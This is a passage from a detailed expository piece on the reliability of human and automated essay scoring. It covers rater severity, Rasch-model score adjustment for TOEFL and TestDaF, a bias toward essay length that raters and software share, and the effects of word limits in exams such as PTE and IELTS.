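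All these rules accept two scores that are close together, but both scores can still be wrong. Denny imagines two students who write borderline essays and need a total of 7 points from two raters to graduate. Ivan fails because two severe raters each give him a 3, while Anita passes because two lenient raters each give her a 4. Neither essay goes to a third rater, because each pair of raters agrees exactly.

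### Braun's Advanced Placement experiment

One way to help Ivan would be to estimate how severe each rater is and adjust the scores. Henry Braun of ETS compared this with the cost and benefit of a second reading in *Calibration of Essay Readers* (1986) and *Understanding Scoring Reliability* (1988). He ran his experiment during live scoring of an Advanced Placement (AP) exam, one of the exams American high-school students take in college-level subjects. Thousands of teachers gather to score these exams. Before the pandemic they met in a convention hall in Cincinnati, where each table scored one question, according to Undark's *Advanced Placement Exams Grading System Gets Low Marks* (2021).

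Braun used three essay questions from the English Literature and Composition exam. In Denny's account of the design, 12 raters in two groups of six scored 32 essays over four days, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. Each rater scored eight essays a day, and so scored all 32 once. Each essay received three readings a day.

This schedule let Braun separate disagreement due to the individual rater, the rater's group, the day and the time of day. Since all the raters scored the same essays, a rater's low average reflected severity rather than weaker essays. Together, the raters also scored all 32 essays every day, so if the average fell from one day to the next, they had become stricter.

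Consistent differences in severity between raters were fairly small. Their variance was only about 15–20% of the variance of the remaining error, which includes a rater being harsh on one essay and generous on the next. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996) likewise concluded in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations* that inconsistency was a much greater problem than severity. Adjusting a rater's scores up or down can't correct inconsistency, but averaging them with another rater's scores reduces its effect.

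Denny reports the following estimates for the total over the three questions.

| Method | Reliability | Extra scoring |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, no adjustment | 0.68 | None |
| One reading, adjusted | 0.72 | 5–7% |
| Two readings | 0.81 | 100% |

The adjusted figure was 0.74, but it fell to 0.72 in a cross-validation on scores that were not used to estimate the adjustment. The adjustment therefore gained 0.04 for about 6% more work, while a second reading gained 0.13 for 100% more. Per extra reading, the adjustment gained about five times as much. Braun recommended adjusting the scores and having raters read only some of the essays twice. Longford (1994), in *A Case for Adjusting Subjectively Rated Scores in the Advanced Placement Tests*, analyzed three AP subjects and showed that adjustments would change some grades.

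Essay length was not among the four sources of disagreement in the analysis. If all 12 raters gave long essays too much credit, those essays would have scored higher in both groups and on all four days, and the higher scores would have been counted as a difference in quality. All three reliability figures may therefore partly reflect a shared bias toward long essays.

### Averaging a bias that raters share

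A simplified version of the earlier equation shows what a second rater can repair:

score = quality + length bias + individual error

Suppose quality has a variance of 1.0, length bias 0.3 and individual error 0.5. Every rater has the same length bias, which is unrelated to quality, and each rater's errors are independent of the others'. A single rater's scores then have a variance of 1.8.

Reliability is the share of that variance that would reappear if a different rater scored the essays. Length bias counts toward it, because the other rater would have the same bias:

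(1.0 + 0.3) ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.72

Averaging two raters halves the error variance to 0.25, and reliability rises:

(1.0 + 0.3) ÷ (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.25) ≈ 0.84

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict the benefit of extra raters, gives the same result. With *k* times as many raters and a starting reliability of *r*, the predicted reliability is *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which here is 2 × 0.72 ÷ 1.72.

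| Raters | Reliability | Share of variance due to length bias | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 17% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 19% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 21% | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 23% | 0.88 |

The second rater makes the scores more accurate, raising their correlation with quality from 0.75 to 0.80. The bias still shifts scores by as many points as before, but it makes up a larger share of the variance because there is less random error. With unlimited raters, reliability would be perfect, but the correlation with quality would reach only 1 ÷ √1.3, or 0.88.

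In this example, removing the length bias would help slightly more than adding a rater. One rater with no length bias and the same amount of individual error would reach a correlation of 1 ÷ √1.5, or 0.82, compared with 0.80 for two biased raters. The costs could differ greatly, though, because hiring another rater is straightforward and nobody has a proven way to remove a preference for length.

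The variances are invented, and the real share of length bias could be much smaller or larger. Raters also vary in how much they like long essays. Averaging their scores would reduce the effect of these differences, like other individual errors, but would leave any preference the raters have on average. The same is true when several annotators compare the same two chatbot answers.

A second rater also can't make up for a student having written only one essay. Denny cites Breland's 1983 estimates of how reliably essays measure general writing ability. One essay had a reliability of 0.42 with one rater and 0.53 with two. Three essays of different kinds, each scored by a different rater, reached 0.79. A program that can afford extra readings may therefore gain more by setting more essays than by having the same essay read twice, though students would need more time to write them.

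### Which essays reach an adjudicator

Adjudication depends on the gap between two scores. In the model, quality and length bias are the same in both scores, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

score 1 − score 2 = error 1 − error 2

An essay that both raters overvalue for its length is therefore no more likely to reach an adjudicator than any other essay.

As an example of the SAT rule, suppose a student writes a long, repetitive essay that deserves a 3 from each rater, or 6 in total.

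| What happens | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters add a point for length | 4 | 4 | Not called | 8 |
| Both raters add two points | 5 | 5 | Not called | 10 |
| Only rater 2 adds a point | 3 | 4 | Not called | 7 |
| Only rater 2 adds two points | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Rater 2 and the expert both add two points | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Adjudication corrects the score only in the fourth case, where length sways one rater by at least two points but not the expert. This might happen if a tired rater starts judging essays by how much of the page they fill. Adjudication can also correct for a rater who strongly dislikes messy handwriting, if the other rater and the expert don't mind it.

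In the last case, adjudication makes the score worse. Adding the first two scores would have given 8, but doubling the expert's score gives 10. Dropping the score furthest from the others would not help either, because it would remove the only correct one. Cases like this would be common if experts and ordinary raters had learned the same preference from the same anchor papers.

### Software as the second opinion

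ETS later replaced one of the TOEFL's two human raters with its e-rater software. ETS's *Reliability and Comparability of TOEFL iBT Scores* (2020) reports that each writing task received one human score and one e-rater score, and both counted. ETS had two people score about 300 responses per task from each test administration to check the software against them. By 2024, according to ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring*, a second person reviewed any response on which the human rater and the AI disagreed.

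Software can also check a human score without contributing to it. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a "check score" model, which compares e-rater's score with the human rater's.

In the version of the TOEFL that began in January 2026, an AI engine scores the emails and discussion posts that students write, according to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025). Human raters score responses when the engine's confidence is low, and they regularly review a random sample of the rest.

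Software such as e-rater can be a useful second rater because fatigue and mood don't affect its scores. ETS studied people who took the TOEFL twice within 30 days. For the essay in which students gave their own opinion, e-rater's scores from the first test correlated at 0.68 with the human scores on the second test's writing section, compared with 0.57 for the first human rater's scores. But software that rewards length will also predict later scores well if human raters reward length and the same students write long essays both times.

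Such software probably rewards length, because it learns from human scores and picks up the raters' biases. Raters' individual errors are mostly unpredictable, so they tend to average out over thousands of training essays. A shared length bias is easy to predict from the word count, so the software learns it along with quality. The software therefore works well as a check on carelessness but poorly for the usual preference for length.

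Several studies support this. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite one in which word count and its square alone accounted for 53% of the variation in human scores. In another study, of an American national writing assessment, the standard version of e-rater gave length more weight than human raters did. In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein found that an early version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length explained, although a later version explained more. The scoring engine for the 2026 TOEFL still uses the number of sentences as one measure of content.

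Agreement with human raters doesn't show whether the software has this bias. Manna and colleagues compared the new engine with pairs of human raters on 1,914 writing responses. The engine's scores correlated with the pair's average at 0.86, while the two raters correlated with each other at 0.85. An average of two scores contains less error than a single score and is easier to match, so a third human rater would be expected to correlate with it at about 0.88, slightly higher than the engine did. A preference for length shared by people and software would raise all of these figures.

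Developers can choose different weights, though. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, tested a version of e-rater that weighted its measures of writing equally instead of using the weights that best predicted human scores. This version was just as reliable, and its scores correlated significantly less with essay length. Ben-Simon and Bennett argue that the features that best predict one group of raters' scores may make little sense to writing teachers.

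A version like Attali's could be a better check on length bias because it differs from the human raters. If a rater gives length a weight of *b* and the software gives it a smaller weight, *c*, the gap between their scores includes (*b* − *c*) × length. Long essays that the rater overvalues would show larger gaps, so more of them would reach an adjudicator. Some of those essays would deserve their high scores, so the adjudicator would have to judge whether the extra length had added anything. The testing program would also have to accept lower agreement between its software and its raters, which developers usually take as a sign that the software has got worse.

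## Modeling rater severity: the Georgia writing test and the German TestDaF

Adjusting for severity could help a student like Ivan, who failed in Denny's example because both his raters were severe. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity from all the essays that rater scored, and then estimates the score Ivan would have received from a rater of average severity. Researchers have applied it to a state writing test in Georgia and to TestDaF, a test of German for foreign applicants to German universities. The model corrects for differences between raters, but if all the raters give extra credit for length, its estimates of text quality will include that credit.

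### How the model works

The original Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is for tests with right and wrong answers. A person's chance of success depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. It is measured in logits and is zero when the two are equally likely.

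An essay score also depends on the rater and the criterion, and it can take more than two values. The many-facet version, which Linacre set out in 1989, therefore compares each score with the one just below it. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes of the TestDaF Institute gives it as

ln(*p*<sub>k</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>k−1</sub>) = *θ* − *β* − *α* − *τ*<sub>k</sub>

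Here *θ* is the quality of the text, *β* the difficulty of the criterion and *α* the severity of the rater. *τ*<sub>k</sub> is a threshold that reflects how hard it is to get from one score to the next.

When the text and the criterion are average and the threshold is zero, the odds of the higher of two neighboring scores depend only on the rater's severity. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of giving the higher score are −0.5, which means odds of 0.61 to 1 and a probability of 0.61 ÷ 1.61, or 0.38. A lenient rater, with a severity of −0.5, gives the higher score with a probability of 0.62.

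Real differences in severity can be much larger. The most severe of the 18 TestDaF raters in Eckes's chapter was 4.64 logits above the most lenient. For a text midway between these two raters on the logit scale, the severe rater would give the higher of two scores 9% of the time and the lenient rater 91%.

The chapter uses 307 essays from October 2001. Two raters scored each essay for overall impression, treatment of the task and language, using four levels numbered 2 to 5. Examinee 111's essay was scored by Raters 13 and 16, the two most severe. Rater 13 gave three 4s, and Rater 16 gave two 5s and a 4. The average of 4.33 rounds down to 4.

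To adjust this score, a program estimates every rater's severity and every text's quality together, finding values that make the expected total scores match the actual ones. It estimates the quality of examinee 111's text at 5.38 logits, the value at which these two raters would be expected to average 4.33. The program then puts 5.38 back into the equation with a severity of zero, which represents an average rater. The table shows the result, using the chapter's thresholds of −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70 and, for simplicity, treating the three criteria as equally difficult.

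| Rater | Severity | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 13 | 2.09 | 2% | 59% | 39% | 4.37 |
| Rater 16 | 2.40 | 3% | 65% | 32% | 4.29 |
| Average rater | 0 | Under 1% | 16% | 84% | 4.84 |

The first two expected scores average 4.33, as they should. The last, 4.84, is the fair score and would move Examinee 111 to the top level.

### Why raters have to share essays

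The program can tell a severe rater from one who got weak essays only if raters score some of the same texts. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 score one pile of essays, Raters 3 and 4 score another, and the first pile gets lower scores. Either the first two raters are more severe or their essays are worse. The equation contains only the difference between quality and severity, *θ* − *α*, so adding one logit to the quality of every essay in the first pile and one to the severity of both its raters leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Test administrators could assign the essays at random and assume that the piles are equally good, but they couldn't check that assumption from the scores.

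The TestDaF raters would have had this problem without Rater 06. The other 17 formed three groups that shared no essays with one another, so Rater 06 scored two essays from each rater's workload. This connected all the raters and required only 34 extra readings. However, Raters 02 and 04 shared essays only with each other and with Rater 06, so only four essays linked them to the rest of the panel. If Rater 06 had misjudged a couple of those, both raters' severity estimates would have been off.

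Even when all the raters are connected, the program can measure each rater's severity only relative to the panel's average. It sets that average to zero because the scores can't show whether the panel as a whole is too harsh. The Council of Europe chapter notes that correcting for overall harshness requires benchmark scores from elsewhere.

### Severity in Georgia and Germany

Engelhard (1994), in *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition With a Many-Faceted Rasch Model*, used the model on 264 compositions from Georgia's 1990 eighth-grade writing test. Fifteen raters and a validity committee had scored them. The raters differed significantly in severity, and two also showed signs of a halo effect.

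About 80% of the scores fell in the two middle categories of the scale, which Engelhard took as a sign that raters were avoiding the extremes. The raw scores also covered a narrow range, though this was less noticeable in the adjusted estimates. Both patterns could arise if most eighth-graders write middling compositions. In the 2001 TestDaF data, 70% of scores were in the two middle categories, and Eckes concluded that the scale was working as intended. Showing that raters avoid extreme scores requires knowing which texts deserved them, and a committee's scores can help establish that.

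TestDaF's results show how much severity can vary even among trained, certified and monitored raters. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analyzed essays by 1,359 examinees from April 2002. The severity of the 29 raters spanned 4.26 logits, about a third of the range among the examinees, and fell into between nine and ten distinguishable levels. In the smaller 2001 data, the most severe rater scored 1.23 points lower than the most lenient after adjustment for the essays each had read, a difference of more than one full level on the four-level scale.

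Two of the 2002 examinees averaged 4.50, enough for the top level. One had a fair score of 4.85. The other, Examinee 504, had two very lenient raters and a fair score of 4.03, one level lower. Fair scores would have changed the writing level of 183 examinees (13.5%) in the 2002 data and 17.3% of examinees in the 2001 data.

Of those 183 changes, 140 were downward. Rounding probably explains part of the imbalance. Six scores can average exactly 3.50, which rounds up to a 4, so even a tiny downward correction lowers the examinee by a level. The next possible average down is 3.33, which needs an upward correction of 0.17 points to become a 4.

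Agreement between raters would not have shown which examinees needed the correction. Raters 13 and 16, who scored Examinee 111, gave identical final levels to 60% of the essays they shared, the second-highest figure among 14 pairs, partly because both were severe. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only 24%, but they ranked the essays fairly similarly, and Rater 03 never gave a lower level than Rater 13.

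TestDaF later adopted fair scores for its writing and speaking sections. It also shifted the emphasis of rater training from making raters equally severe toward making each rater consistent. Eckes cites the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who advised programs to accept stable differences between raters "as a fact of life" and compensate for them.

### Consistency and interactions

Severity adjustment works only if each rater's severity is consistent, which fit statistics measure. The program squares the difference between each score and its expected value, then divides by the average squared difference that chance would produce. The average of these ratios should be about 1.

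With the TestDaF thresholds, an average rater's expected score for an average text is about 3.5, and the typical squared difference from it is 0.30. The ratio of the actual squared difference to the typical one is about 0.8 for a score of 4 and 0.9 for a 3, so neither score is surprising. For a 5, it is about 7. A rater with many ratios that high will average well above 1, which suggests erratic scoring. An average well below 1 means the scores are more predictable than they should be, perhaps because the rater sticks to the middle of the scale or gives every criterion the same score.

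The two common versions are outfit and infit. Outfit is the simple average, so a few very unexpected scores can raise it sharply. Infit gives more weight to texts whose quality is close to the rater's cutoff between two scores, and it is better at detecting many smaller surprises. On both measures, all 29 raters in the 2002 writing data fell within the common rule-of-thumb range of 0.5 to 1.5. On a stricter range of 0.7 to 1.3, about a quarter were too predictable and none were too erratic.

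A rater can be consistent overall and still be harsh in particular situations. Researchers look for this by adding interaction terms to the equation, such as one for each combination of rater and criterion. If Rater 5 is severe in general but even more severe about language, the term for that combination will differ from zero.

Eckes found notable interactions in 33 of the 87 combinations of rater and criterion (37.9%), when chance alone would produce about four. Raters evidently disagreed about how strict to be on each criterion. Only 3.6% of the combinations of rater and examinee showed notable interactions, no more than chance would produce.

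The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because each rater gave an examinee only three scores. In the 2001 data, Rater 05 gave Examinee 295 a total of 12 when the model predicted 9.1. The difference is almost a full level on every criterion, but with only three scores it was not significant on the usual test. A rater who favored long essays would also be hard to spot one examinee at a time. Sorting the essays into short and long would combine the evidence from dozens of scores.

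Eckes did this for gender. The essays carried the examinees' full names, which could have influenced raters. TestDaF later dropped this practice. Some research suggests that raters can also guess a writer's gender from handwriting. Only one of 58 combinations of rater and gender stood out, so there was little sign that individual raters treated men and women differently from the way their colleagues did.

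However, women scored 0.44 logits higher than men on average, and the model could not show whether they wrote better or the whole panel favored them. Eckes concluded that the panel was not biased, because earlier research had found that women do slightly better on essay writing, by 0.09 standard deviations. The TestDaF gap is small too, working out at about 0.16 standard deviations, but the comparison can't rule out a slight bias. The examinees were also a self-selected group from dozens of countries and may have differed from the people in the earlier studies.

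### What severity adjustment leaves out

A rater who avoids extreme scores is too harsh on excellent texts and too generous to poor ones, so a single severity figure may make the rater look average. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, used a model that adds a second figure for each rater, which multiplies the thresholds between scores. In this model, a rater who overuses the middle categories needs a much better text before giving the top score and a much worse one before giving the bottom score.

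Eckes and Jin applied this model to the 2001 TestDaF data and to another set of German writing scores. In both, raters differed in how much they used the middle of the scale, and accounting for this changed how examinees ranked. An earlier simulation showed that ignoring such differences biases the estimates. Eckes and Jin also warn against diagnosing the problem from fit statistics alone, because halo and other effects can also produce low values.

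Fair scores can also look more precise than they are. Examinee 230 in the 2001 data had two lenient raters, and the adjustment lowered the average from 3.83 to 3.39, which moved the examinee down a level. But the estimate of this text's quality has a standard error of 0.80 logits, so with a 95% margin, an average rater's expected score could be anywhere from about 3.0 to 3.8, which includes both levels. Examinee 111's move up a level is more certain, because the same calculation gives a range of about 4.5 to 5.0.

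The true margins are probably wider. The model treats an examinee's six scores as independent, but three come from one rater and three from another. If a rater's first impression influences all three of their scores, those scores contain less information than the model assumes.

Adjustment also does not correct a rater's random inconsistency, which was a much bigger problem than severity in Braun's Advanced Placement experiment. It moves every score toward what the average rater would have given, which is an improvement only if the average rater is right. If most of a panel is too easily impressed by stock phrases, the one rater who marks essays down for them will look severe, and the program will adjust that rater's scores upward.

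### When every rater rewards length

Suppose two texts, one of 200 words and one of 400, both have a quality of 1.0 logits. The average length is 300 words, and every rater adds 0.5 logits for each 100 words above the average and subtracts 0.5 for each 100 below. The raters then score the short text as if its quality were 0.5 logits and the long one as if it were 1.5.

Suppose instead that the raters ignore length, and the two texts have true qualities of 0.5 and 1.5. Every possible score has the same probability as before, so the program will estimate the same qualities, and the fit statistics will be equally good. More essays or more raters would make the estimates more precise but would not help to distinguish the two cases.

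The algebra is the same as for raters with no essays in common. Let *L* be a text's length in hundreds of words above the average, and let *b*<sub>j</sub> be rater *j*'s credit for length. The equation becomes

ln(*p*<sub>k</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>k−1</sub>) = *θ* + *b*<sub>j</sub>*L* − *β* − *α* − *τ*<sub>k</sub>

Each rater's credit can be split into the panel's average credit, *b*, and that rater's departure from it, *d*<sub>j</sub>. The length part is then *bL* + *d*<sub>j</sub>*L*. Since *bL* is the same for every rater who scores the text, the program cannot separate it from *θ* and estimates *θ* + *bL* as the text's quality. An interaction between rater and length can measure the departures, because they make raters disagree about the same text.

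| Rater | Credit if the panel rewards length | Credit if the panel is fair on average | Estimated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The right response to these estimates therefore depends on whether the panel is fair on average. If it is, Rater A penalizes length and needs retraining, while Rater B is a model to follow. If the panel rewards length, Rater A is the least biased of the three. Retraining every rater who stands out in the interaction would make the raters more alike, but might do so by teaching Rater A to reward length more.

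Using length as a predictor of quality would show how much higher longer texts score, but not how much of that difference they deserve. The same limit applies when researchers fit Rasch models to people's ratings of AI output.

Raters sometimes share the same preferences. Wang and Engelhard (2019), in *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments*, studied 20 intensively trained raters who all scored the same 100 essays by American seventh-graders. They used an unfolding model, which places essays and raters along a line so that each rater gives the highest scores to the nearest essays. On one of the two scoring criteria, the essays covered more than 11 units of this line and the raters only about one, so the raters had very similar preferences. They generally preferred longer essays.

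Wang and Engelhard calculated that one rater's closeness to an essay on that line correlated with the essay's word count at 0.82. This is little evidence about that rater in particular, because all 20 raters' scores determined where the essays lay, and the raters were so close together that the others would probably have had similar correlations. Wang and Engelhard present such preferences as a possible source of construct-irrelevant variance, but longer essays may also have had better-developed ideas.

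### Expert scores and the lens model

Measuring a credit that all the raters share requires information from outside the panel. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) distinguishes methods that compare raters with each other from those that compare them with an external standard, usually scores that experts have agreed on. Scores from Georgia's validity committee could serve as such a standard.

In *A Tale of Two Models*, Engelhard, Wang and Wind (2018) took the external approach with the same 20 raters and 100 essays. They fitted a Rasch model to whether each rater's scores matched those of a panel of three experts. Individual raters matched the experts 55–70% of the time. They matched more often on language and conventions (72%) than on ideas and organization (54%), perhaps because errors are easier to recognize than a well-developed idea. Three raters were significantly more accurate on one criterion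 than on the other, though one such result would be expected by chance.

This version of the model can't detect a length bias because it treats scores that are too high and scores that are too low as the same kind of error. A rater who overscored long essays and underscored short ones would only look inaccurate. Recording the direction of each error and comparing it with the essay's length would expose the bias, but would still measure only how the raters' credit for length differs from the experts', as in Fleckenstein and colleagues' comparison of student teachers with ETS raters.

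The lens model offers a more direct way to study what raters respond to. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it in the 1950s to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. A rater can't see writing ability, only cues such as length, spelling, vocabulary and the order of ideas. The cues are like a lens between the ability and the judgment. Researchers usually estimate two equations, one for the rater's scores and one for an independent measure of the same ability:

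rater's score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × length + *w*<sub>2</sub> × errors + *w*<sub>3</sub> × vocabulary + …

independent measure = *v*<sub>1</sub> × length + *v*<sub>2</sub> × errors + *v*<sub>3</sub> × vocabulary + …

The first set of weights shows how much the rater relies on each cue, and the second shows how informative each cue is. Engelhard and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Cooksey that compared the two for teachers' judgments of their students' reading. The three cues included socioeconomic status, and standardized reading tests served as the independent measure. The comparison would show whether teachers gave socioeconomic status more weight than the test scores justified.

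For essays, the independent measure could be the same students' untimed writing. If length had a standardized weight of 0.5 in predicting a rater's scores and 0.3 in predicting the independent measure, the rater might be relying on length too much. But the weights depend on which cues the researchers include. If they count words and errors but don't measure how well the argument is developed, some of the credit for development will show up as a weight on length. This would probably affect the rater's equation more, because the rater was scoring the development in that particular essay, so an honest rater could seem biased.

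Engelhard and colleagues object that this method needs a separate regression for every rater, and they prefer Rasch models that put all the raters on one scale. Their models are better for comparing raters' overall accuracy, but they don't produce the weights on separate cues needed to study length bias. The two methods could be combined, using a Rasch model to identify inaccurate raters and regressions to find which cues mislead them.

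With manipulated texts, researchers don't have to decide which cues to include. Two versions of an essay that differ only in padding could go into live scoring in the same way as Rater 06's shared essays, with no rater seeing both. Other essays would already connect the raters, so the program could adjust for their severity and estimate how much higher or lower the padded version scored. If adding 100 words of padding raised the essay's estimated quality by 0.3 logits, apart from chance, the panel's average credit for length would be at least 0.3 logits, and more if the padding had made the essay worse.

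## Word limits: what examinations gain and lose by fixing length

Training raters and adjusting their scores leave students free to write as much as they like, whereas a word limit makes essays more alike in length. A preference for long essays then shifts scores by fewer points, even if raters value length as much as before. Examinations set word limits in very different ways, and some limits give students new reasons to pad an essay or cut good material from it.

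### A range, a minimum and a maximum

PTE Academic, a computer-based English test for university admissions and visas, sets a word range for essays. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, an essay of 200–300 words earns 2 points for "form". An essay of 120–199 or 301–380 words earns 1 point, and a shorter or longer one earns none. A zero for form also cancels the essay's other points, including up to 6 for content and 6 for development and structure. An excellent essay would therefore lose one point at 380 words and all its points at 381.

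Only software appears to enforce this range. Human experts review each essay's content, development and range of language, but not its form. Students have a strong incentive to stay in the range, and the checklist in Pearson's *How to prepare for the PTE essay writing task* includes a reminder to do so. If the points are added together, a student who has written 300 words and thought of another example benefits from adding it only if it gains more than the one point lost for exceeding the limit.

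IELTS, another English test for study and migration, sets only minimum lengths, 150 words for the first writing task and 250 for the second, and does not penalize longer answers. Its organizers warn that a very long essay may drift off the question and leave no time for corrections. A long first answer also leaves less time for the second, which counts twice as much.

IELTS no longer makes a fixed deduction for essays below the minimum length. According to *"Under the word count" penalty update for IELTS Writing Task 2*, on the coaching site IELTS Liz, a short essay used to get only a 5 out of 9 for how well it answered the question, one of four equally weighted criteria. A 249-word essay that deserved an 8 on all four would have averaged 7.25. Raters now have to judge how much the shortness matters. IELTS's *Writing Band Descriptors* (2023) lists a significantly short answer as a possible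 reason for a 3 in vocabulary, because it may show too little of what the writer can do. Only answers of 20 words or fewer get an automatic score, which is 1.

An essay of 240 words could in principle still score well, but students have little reason to risk it. IELTS Liz recommends writing 270–290 words, comfortably above the minimum.

The International Baccalaureate (IB), an international school-leaving program, sets a 4,000-word maximum for its extended essay, an independent research project. IB's *Examiner Instructions 2025* (2025) tells raters to stop reading at that limit. Writing more carries no explicit penalty, but raters can't give credit for anything past the limit, which may include the conclusion. *word count*, a school web page that quotes the IB's guide, says raters treat any analysis beyond the limit as if the student had never written it. The IB will assess a new version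 of the essay from May 2027, according to IB's *DP extended essay updates*. *Assessment criteria*, another school page, quotes the same 4,000-word rule from the new guide.

Students therefore gain nothing by exceeding the limit, but they have no particular reason to stop well before it. Raters also have to find the right place to stop marking. Cambridge International's *What happens if a student goes over the word limit* describes a similar rule for an individual report, which the external rater marks only up to 2,000 words. It specifies Microsoft Word for the count because other software may give a different total. A difference of a few words would hardly matter under a rule like this, but at PTE's outer limits it could determine whether an essay gets any points.

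### How a narrower range weakens the correlation

Length and score correlated at 0.62 on the SAT. If essays had varied less in length, the correlation would have been lower even with the same raters. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let *r* be the original correlation and *u* the new standard deviation of length divided by the old one. The new correlation is

*ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

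Halving the spread of word counts makes *u* equal to 0.5:

(0.5 × 0.62) ÷ √(1 − 0.62² + 0.5² × 0.62²) ≈ 0.37

Length now accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores instead of 38%, but raters still give the same average credit for each extra word. The percentage fell because the essays now differ less in length.

The table applies the formula to several cases, assuming that SAT essay lengths followed a bell curve. In each row, a "long" essay is one standard deviation above the average length, and a "short" one is one standard deviation below it.

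| Essays included | Standard deviation of length | Correlation with score | Average score gap, long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 words | 0.62 | 2.1 points |
| Only those of 250 words or more | 57 words | 0.48 | 1.5 points |
| A set with half the spread | 41 words | 0.37 | 1.1 points |
| Only those of 200–300 words | 28 words | 0.26 | 0.7 points |

In every row, 100 extra words are still associated with about 1.3 more points. People running a testing program who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that their raters had stopped caring about length. A minimum also has much less effect than a range, because it doesn't limit the longest essays. Word limits also don't control how much paper a handwritten essay fills, which may have had a small separate effect on SAT scores.

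The formula describes what happens when researchers discard essays outside a range, but under a real limit students change what they write. Suppose every student moves halfway toward the average length without making the essay better or worse. The earlier equation, with separate weights for quality and length, allowed two explanations for a correlation of 0.60. If raters ignore length, the correlation stays at 0.60, because the longer essays still come from the better writers. Each extra word is then associated with twice as large a score increase as before, because a given difference in length now reflects twice the difference in quality. If raters give length heavy weight, the correlation falls to about 0.42.

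If an examination program introduced a word limit and the correlation between length and score then fell, that would be some evidence that its raters had been rewarding length for itself. The evidence would be weak, though, because students would not all shorten their essays in proportion. If every good writer stopped exactly at a 300-word limit, the correlation could fall even with perfectly fair raters.

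### Studies of limits

There is little direct evidence on whether word limits make scores fairer. The most useful study would have the same raters score essays written with and without a limit, then compare the scores with an independent measure of quality. No such study seems to have been published.

The closest studies changed the required length but did not report how scores changed. *The Impact of Changing Writing Task Word Limits on Written Performance* (Szabó, 2020) examined a plan to shorten the writing tasks in ECL, a European family of language examinations. The required length fell from 125 words to 100 at the lowest of three levels, from 200 to 150 at the middle level and from 300 to 200 at the highest. Mock candidates wrote answers to the old and new versions, and software measured six properties of each text, such as sentence complexity and how closely the sentences were connected.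 None of the 30 comparisons showed a significant difference.

Szabó concluded that the shorter tasks were no easier and still tested the same skills, but groups of only 7 to 20 texts are too small to support that conclusion. With the smallest groups, the study would have missed a difference of a full standard deviation about half the time. Szabó also deliberately left human judgment out of the comparison, and the software measures can't show how raters would have responded to the shorter texts.

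In *The Impact of Test Length on Raters' Mental Processes* (Nikmard and Tavassoli, 2023), twelve learners of English each wrote three essays, with minimums of 200, 250 and 300 words and proportionate time limits. Three raters scored the essays on the IELTS scales and explained their scores aloud. They made 441 comments about the shortest version, 434 about the middle one and 441 about the longest, and the topics of the comments did not differ significantly across the three lengths.

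The researchers concluded that test developers need not worry about length influencing scores. But they did not compare the scores themselves, and raters explaining their decisions in a rubric's terms may not mention length even if it affects them. The Massachusetts raters had likewise denied treating typed essays differently. Each minimum length also had its own topic, so a difference between topics could have hidden an effect of length.

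Barkaoui (2016), in *What changes and what doesn't*, found that among people who took IELTS more than once, longer essays tended to score higher. Length evidently still goes with higher scores when an examination sets only a minimum word count. The longer essays also tended to have more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, so they probably deserved some of their advantage.

How raters treat essays just outside a limit is even less clear. *IELTS Writing Scales Review and Update* (IELTS, 2023) describes a survey of 436 raters and three smaller discussion groups, in which raters wanted more guidance on scoring short essays written on a computer. If they were unsure, two raters may well have treated the same 235-word essay differently, which a fixed deduction would have prevented.

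Comparing essays of 245 and 255 words may not isolate the effect of the IELTS 250-word minimum on scores, because the students who wrote them could differ in ability as well as essay length. Those who finish just above 250 may have counted their words and added a sentence to get there, while those just below may have run out of time.

### Fluency, padding and lost conclusions

A maximum length can hide a skill that the examination is supposed to measure. With a 300-word limit, a language student fluent enough to write 450 good words in the time available can use the spare time to improve the essay, but can't show that fluency directly. Szabó notes that text length is one of the differences between levels on the common European scale of language ability. A shorter text also gives raters a smaller, and so probably less reliable, sample.

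A minimum word count encourages padding. A student who has made a complete case in 230 words may repeat it to reach the minimum, or add the kind of stock phrasing that Bejar and colleagues studied. Padding makes length a worse guide to quality, because a thin essay can be as long as a well-developed one. Raters who still use length as a shortcut will make more mistakes.

Other parts of examination rubrics are meant to discourage padding. Pearson gives no points to an essay that fails to address the question properly because much of it is memorized. The IELTS scales list repetition and memorized phrases as features of weak answers. These rules should catch crude padding, but a sentence that restates the argument in new words is much harder to penalize.

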